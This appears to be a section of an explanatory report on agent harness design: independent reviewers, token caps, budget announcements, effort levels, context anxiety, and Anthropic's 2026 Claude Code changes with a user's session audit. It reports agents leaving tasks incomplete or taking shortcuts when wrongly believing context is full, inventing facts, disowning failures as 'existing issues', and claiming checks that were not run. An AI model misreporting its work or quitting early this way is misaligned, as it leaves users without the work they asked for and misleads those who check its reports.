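Rejecting an agent's attempt to finish adds many steps because the agent reopens work that may already be right. After a simulated user rejected their work, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps, and they changed files in 86–96% of those runs. A milder design, which asked the agent to recheck before it was due to finish, raised accuracy by 4.8 and 4.1 points, at 1.13 and 1.20 times the cost respectively.

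The reviewer is the best remedy here for superficial checks because it doesn't depend on the agent's choice of tests. It was a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started without the agent's conversation. It could run commands in the agent's workspace but wasn't allowed to change the work, and it sent any problems it found back to the agent to fix. In one task, the agent, MiniMax-M2.5, tested its search pattern for log entries and reported that it was done. The reviewer then tried an entry with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed. The agent corrected the pattern and passed the task.

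Giving the reviewer the full record of the agent's work raised the cost of the review by 29–43% and didn't consistently improve results, so Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer only the task and the changes. More review helps a little. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one round of review (at a total cost of $0.47 per run), 65.6% with two ($0.61) and 66.1% with four ($0.77). Four independent reviewers in a single round reached 65.8% for $0.62.

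The reviewer's advantage was clearest on work that is hard to test automatically. In blind comparisons, human raters judged games, 3D scenes and other visual work made with and without each addition (a reviewer, initial instructions or reminders). The share who preferred the version made with a reviewer was 13 to 24 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the original. Versions made with initial instructions or with reminders each trailed the original by about three points.

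None of these scores measures whether the agent's report was honest. A reviewer that sees only the task and the changes can find a broken checkout, but it can't tell that the agent claimed to have tested it. Catching unreported failures and invented checks still requires comparing the report with the log. If the harness runs the final tests itself, as with the checklist of requirements, it can also attach their output to the report.

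## Setting budgets, effort levels and brevity instructions in a product

A product can control how much work an agent does through hard caps, effort levels, instructions to be brief, and announced budgets. An announced budget tells the agent how much it can use, whether or not a cap enforces it. All four apply after the model is trained, so their effects are easier to test than those of a length penalty in training.

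### What a hard cap costs

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested token caps by having Qwen3-Coder-30B repair 136 short Python functions, four times each under every condition. After each attempt, the model received only the number of hidden tests passed. With only a 40,000-token safety limit, which the model didn't know about, it repaired the function in 73.5% of runs. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, it succeeded in 53.5%. Tokens per repaired function fell from 13,720 to 1,179.

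That twelvefold saving overstates the cap's benefit, because a quarter of the uncapped runs reached the safety limit without succeeding, and those runs used well over half of all the tokens. A developer needs to know the price of the successes that the cap prevented. Running without the cap took 9,458 more tokens per run and raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, which is about 47,000 tokens for each additional repair. That is less than 50 cents at the GPT-5 prices quoted earlier, even if every token is billed as output.

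Looser caps do less harm. On a second set of 18 tasks, the success rate was 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four. Letting the agent hand in its current work when the cap ends the run also helps. Nabi and colleagues' harness discarded late attempts without testing them. In *Done, But Still Working*, letting the agent submit its current patch removed most of the loss from a cap on turns.

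Some runs that hit a cap would have failed anyway. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their model's abilities into something cheap and reusable. The harness stopped 21 of 60 runs at that limit. When the experimenters repeated those 21 with the budget stated but not enforced, some agents improved substantially. But across all 60 runs, the number whose product was clearly worse than asking the model directly fell only from 48 to 47.

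### Whether to tell the agent its budget

Nabi and colleagues also tested whether telling an agent about its token cap improves its performance. With the 1,532-token cap, the model succeeded in 53.5% of runs with no added message, 57.9% when told its budget, and 60.7% when given a placebo, an unrelated sentence of the same length. Compared with the placebo, announcing the budget lowered success by 2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7), and by 4.2 points at a tighter cap (−8.1 to −0.2). Announcing the budget didn't save tokens either, and a running countdown did no better than a neutral line added on each turn.

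Nobody knows why the unrelated sentence helped. It described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations, which may have changed the model's behaviour, and the experimenters tried only one wording. Still, anyone who tests a prompt with a new instruction only against the same prompt without it could mistake this kind of effect for a benefit of what the instruction says.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with agents that search the web. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages. After every tool result, the harness showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

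The two results are compatible because the search agents were far below their limit. Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question and opened one or two pages, then stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. It did more when shown its remaining budget. With a limit of ten calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question. The 31% saving that Liu and colleagues report comes from comparing the tracked agent with an untracked one that had ten times the budget.

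Their tracker also came with advice on how to act at each stage of the budget, and they had no placebo, so the count alone may not explain all of the improvement. Nabi and colleagues add that an agent can count its calls exactly but can't reliably estimate its tokens. The form of the information also matters in timed negotiations. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), showing models the remaining time often improved their results, but repeating the original deadline did not reliably do so.

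Telling an agent its budget is most likely to help when the agent would otherwise stop with much of it unused. If the budget allows only one or two attempts, the agent can't do much with the information.

### When the model misjudges its limit

A model can also rush its work because it wrongly estimates that it is near a limit. In September 2025, the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained in its context window. When it estimated that the window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left.

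A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent this, so Cognition added another at the end. It also tried switching on a context window of a million tokens while letting the agent use only 200,000 of them, and the model behaved normally. This is good evidence that the model's belief about its limit was causing the shortcuts. Cognition gives no failure rates, though, so the size of the effect is unknown.

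This behaviour is known as "context anxiety". In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for it in six models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. They counted a failure as anxiety if the model gave up and claimed it lacked the capacity. Anxiety accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's. After adjusting for the model and the number of discs, they found that answers expressing this worry were 15% less accurate, and that the correct ones among them used 54% more tokens.

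However, they didn't vary the limit or what the models knew about it, so the worry could be a result of struggling with the puzzle. The worry also wasn't always unreasonable, since the hardest puzzles take 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, and some of the models' limits were around 60,000.

Newer models react differently as their context window fills. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models free up space by summarizing older parts of their own conversations (compaction). When the harness warned that a 64,000-token limit was near, Claude Opus 5.5 usually answered straight away. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually compacted the conversation and carried on. On questions about a large collection of documents, Opus scored lower at small budgets than when the harness did the compaction for it.

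Devoto and colleagues told the models to consider compacting only once the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi first compacted a 128,000-token window when it was 29% full instead of 84%, and DeepSeek also compacted much earlier. With windows of that size or larger, both models scored about eight points lower without the instruction than when the harness did the compacting, a difference of roughly seven of the 90 questions. Opus compacted even earlier than Kimi without a comparable loss, so compacting early isn't always harmful. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi's early compaction may come from a training penalty on long runs, but they didn't test this.

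### What an effort level controls

An effort level is less predictable than a cap. Claude Code sends the level to the model with each request. Since Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, the model has also used adaptive thinking, where it sets the length of its own reasoning on each turn. A high level makes long reasoning more likely but doesn't guarantee any reasoning on a particular turn.

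Replying to a complaint on the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (posting as bcherny) reported that he had read five of a user's transcripts and confirmed that every request had used high effort. Claude had still produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a setting that turns off adaptive thinking and gives the model a fixed reasoning budget.

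The user tried it and soon reported similarly poor results, but another user said the setting made a huge difference. The five transcripts were submitted because they had gone wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is. They also don't show that the missing reasoning caused the fabrications. Anthropic could test that by rerunning the same turns many times with and without adaptive thinking. A developer who wants to know what an effort setting is doing should record the share of turns with no reasoning, because the setting alone isn't enough to determine that share.

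### The Claude Code changes of 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes, all intended to save time or tokens.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium, because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default. On 7 April, it restored high effort as the default.

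On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumed sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. By then, the cached copy of the conversation had expired, so the model had to process everything again at full price. To reduce that cost, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning on every later turn, leaving the agent with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

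The constant deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner, even though the change was meant to save tokens. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The harm came from a programming mistake, so this episode doesn't show what deleting the reasoning once would have done.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a brevity instruction to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in every session). The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss in performance. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of them, the brevity instruction lowered scores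 by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't explain how a limit on visible text made the code worse. Perhaps the model does some of its planning in the text between tool calls, particularly on turns without separate reasoning. Kimi-K3 wrote far more visible text when Zeng and colleagues switched its reasoning off, which fits this idea, but nobody has tested the idea in Claude Code.

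The changes overlapped, and each affected different users:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| Before 4 March | None of the three |
| 4–25 March | Medium effort by default |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort by default, and the bug in resumed sessions |
| 7–9 April | The bug in resumed sessions |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–19 April | Word limits, alongside the release of Opus 4.7 |

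### What the audit of 6,852 sessions found

The most detailed complaint is Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 sessions, which she posted as issue 42796 in Claude Code's GitHub repository (benvanik, 2026, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*). Claude wrote the report from the logs. TechRadar reported her saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

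| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Laurenzo detected early stops with a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to stop. It searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and sent the agent back to work if it found one. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that date.

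That zero is weak evidence, because someone apparently wrote the hook only after the problems began, adding each phrase in response to an incident. The audit's breakdown by type also lists only 18 firings for stopping prematurely, compared with 73 for disowning a failure ("existing issue") and 40 for asking permission. The hook would fire on "existing issue" even if the failure really had existed before. The types add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, and neither matches the total of 173.

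#### Whether Anthropic's changes explain it

Anthropic's first change, lowering the default effort in March, came too late to have caused most of the fall in reading. Reads per edit were already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February and 3.2 the following week. More than four-fifths of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had happened by the middle period. The complaint also circulated on Hacker News as an issue with "Feb updates".

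The audit's estimates of reasoning length show the same timing. Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning in March, so the audit estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block. Where both were visible, the two lengths correlated at 0.97. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by late February. It was about 560 in the first five days of March and 600 from 12 March on. If those estimates are right, the medium default hardly changed how much the model reasoned in these sessions. The estimates might be wrong, because nobody could check the correlation after the reasoning was hidden.

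Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. Cherny replied to the audit that hiding the reasoning didn't affect how much Claude reasoned, but that two other changes could have reduced it. These were the medium default, which he dated to 3 March, and the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February with adaptive thinking as its default. But that launch changed both the model and the way it allocated reasoning, so the dates alone can't show whether the new model or adaptive thinking mattered.

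The work also changed. According to the audit, the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running more than five or ten, across ten projects. The good period contains about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the period from 8 March. New projects may need a different amount of reading. If agents delegated their reading to subagents, the main sessions could also have shown fewer reads even though the agents had just as much information about the code.

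The logs seem to come from one heavy user, although Laurenzo reported similar experiences across her team. Benvanik calls them "my extensive data", and a closing note credits "Ben" with the hook and the analysis. Most of the January logs are lost, so the good period covers only two weeks, and reads per edit were already falling steeply in that time.

The 120-fold rise in monthly cost mentioned earlier is also unreliable. It is an estimate based on Amazon's prices for the same model, while the subscription actually cost $400 in both months. The February estimate is based on 1,498 requests, but the audit counts 5,608 user prompts that month. Each prompt should need at least one request, so most of February's requests are probably missing.

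The complaints may still have been justified. Interruptions tripled after 7 March, which is consistent with some further harm from the medium default, although frustrated users may also interrupt more readily. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) found the same complaint on X, GitHub and Reddit. But we can't tell from these logs how much of the decline came from Anthropic's changes.

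#### What the postmortem leaves open

The postmortem convincingly explains some complaints, especially those about forgetful sessions and usage limits that ran out too soon. It establishes that Anthropic lowered effort and imposed word limits, and that users complained after the first change. It doesn't report how much harm the medium default or the bug caused. The only figure it gives is the 3% drop on one unnamed evaluation.

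It doesn't discuss the decline in February, adaptive thinking or the turns without reasoning. Yet Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Cherny had pointed to adaptive thinking when responding to the controversy. InfoQ (2026) notes that users on Reddit raised another omission, that Claude Code delegates some of its work to subagents running the cheaper Haiku model.

Anthropic could settle much of this by running the February and March versions of Claude Code on the same long tasks, with adaptive thinking on and off at each effort level. Users could look for evidence by comparing their own logs from 10–15 April, when none of the three changes was in force, with those from the weeks before. The audit ends on 1 April, so it can't provide this comparison.

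### Why Anthropic's tests missed the harm

Anthropic's tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort, which Anthropic judged worth the time saved. But a small average loss can include a large loss on a few tasks. If one task in ten is long and difficult, a setting that lowers success on those tasks by 20 percentage points lowers the average by only two. A developer who uses Claude Code mainly for such tasks would see nearly the full 20-point drop.

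The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, whereas a typical automated test starts a fresh session and runs without a pause. Anthropic's staff were also using different builds from the public. Even when they tested the public builds, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of their command-line sessions. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and everyday internal use. Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause.

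The evaluations that Anthropic ran before imposing the word limits didn't include the one that later showed a drop. Even a suitable evaluation can miss a loss of this size if it has too few tasks or runs. Based on the earlier figures for Qwen3.6-27B, detecting a three-point change between separate sets of runs would take about 530 tasks with two runs each. A smaller test that finds no significant difference provides very little evidence that the instruction is safe.

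### Releasing a change safely

Anthropic has promised to evaluate each model more broadly, release changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. A developer planning a similar change can do the same and apply the lessons from the experiments above.

1. **Change one thing at a time.** Test the change separately on every model that will receive it. For a new line in the prompt, include a version with an unrelated sentence of the same length, since Nabi and colleagues found that such a sentence can move results by seven points.
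2. **Test hard and long tasks, and report them separately.** Include jobs that run for hours and sessions that a user leaves and resumes. Use the build that customers will get.
3. **Measure behaviour as well as scores.** Record how often the agent edits files it hasn't read, produces no reasoning, leaves required work undone or skips a check after its last edit. If the share of edits to unread files rises from 6% to 12%, about 350 edits in each group are enough to detect it, or more if edits from the same session resemble each other. Detecting a fall in success from 70% to 67% takes about 3,800 runs in each group. A behavioural change is only a warning, because an agent that reads less may simply have stopped reading files it didn't need.
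4. **Release it to a random share of users.** Keep everything else the same for the others, and run the comparison long enough to include long projects. Random assignment separates the effect of the change from new projects, heavier use and growing frustration, which Laurenzo's audit could not do.
5. **Prepare the way back before the release.** Decide which results will end the trial, and keep the old setting available as a switch. Tell users what has changed, but don't rely on them to undo it. Most Claude Code users kept the medium default even after Anthropic had added notices and a selector, and it took Anthropic 34 days to restore the old one.
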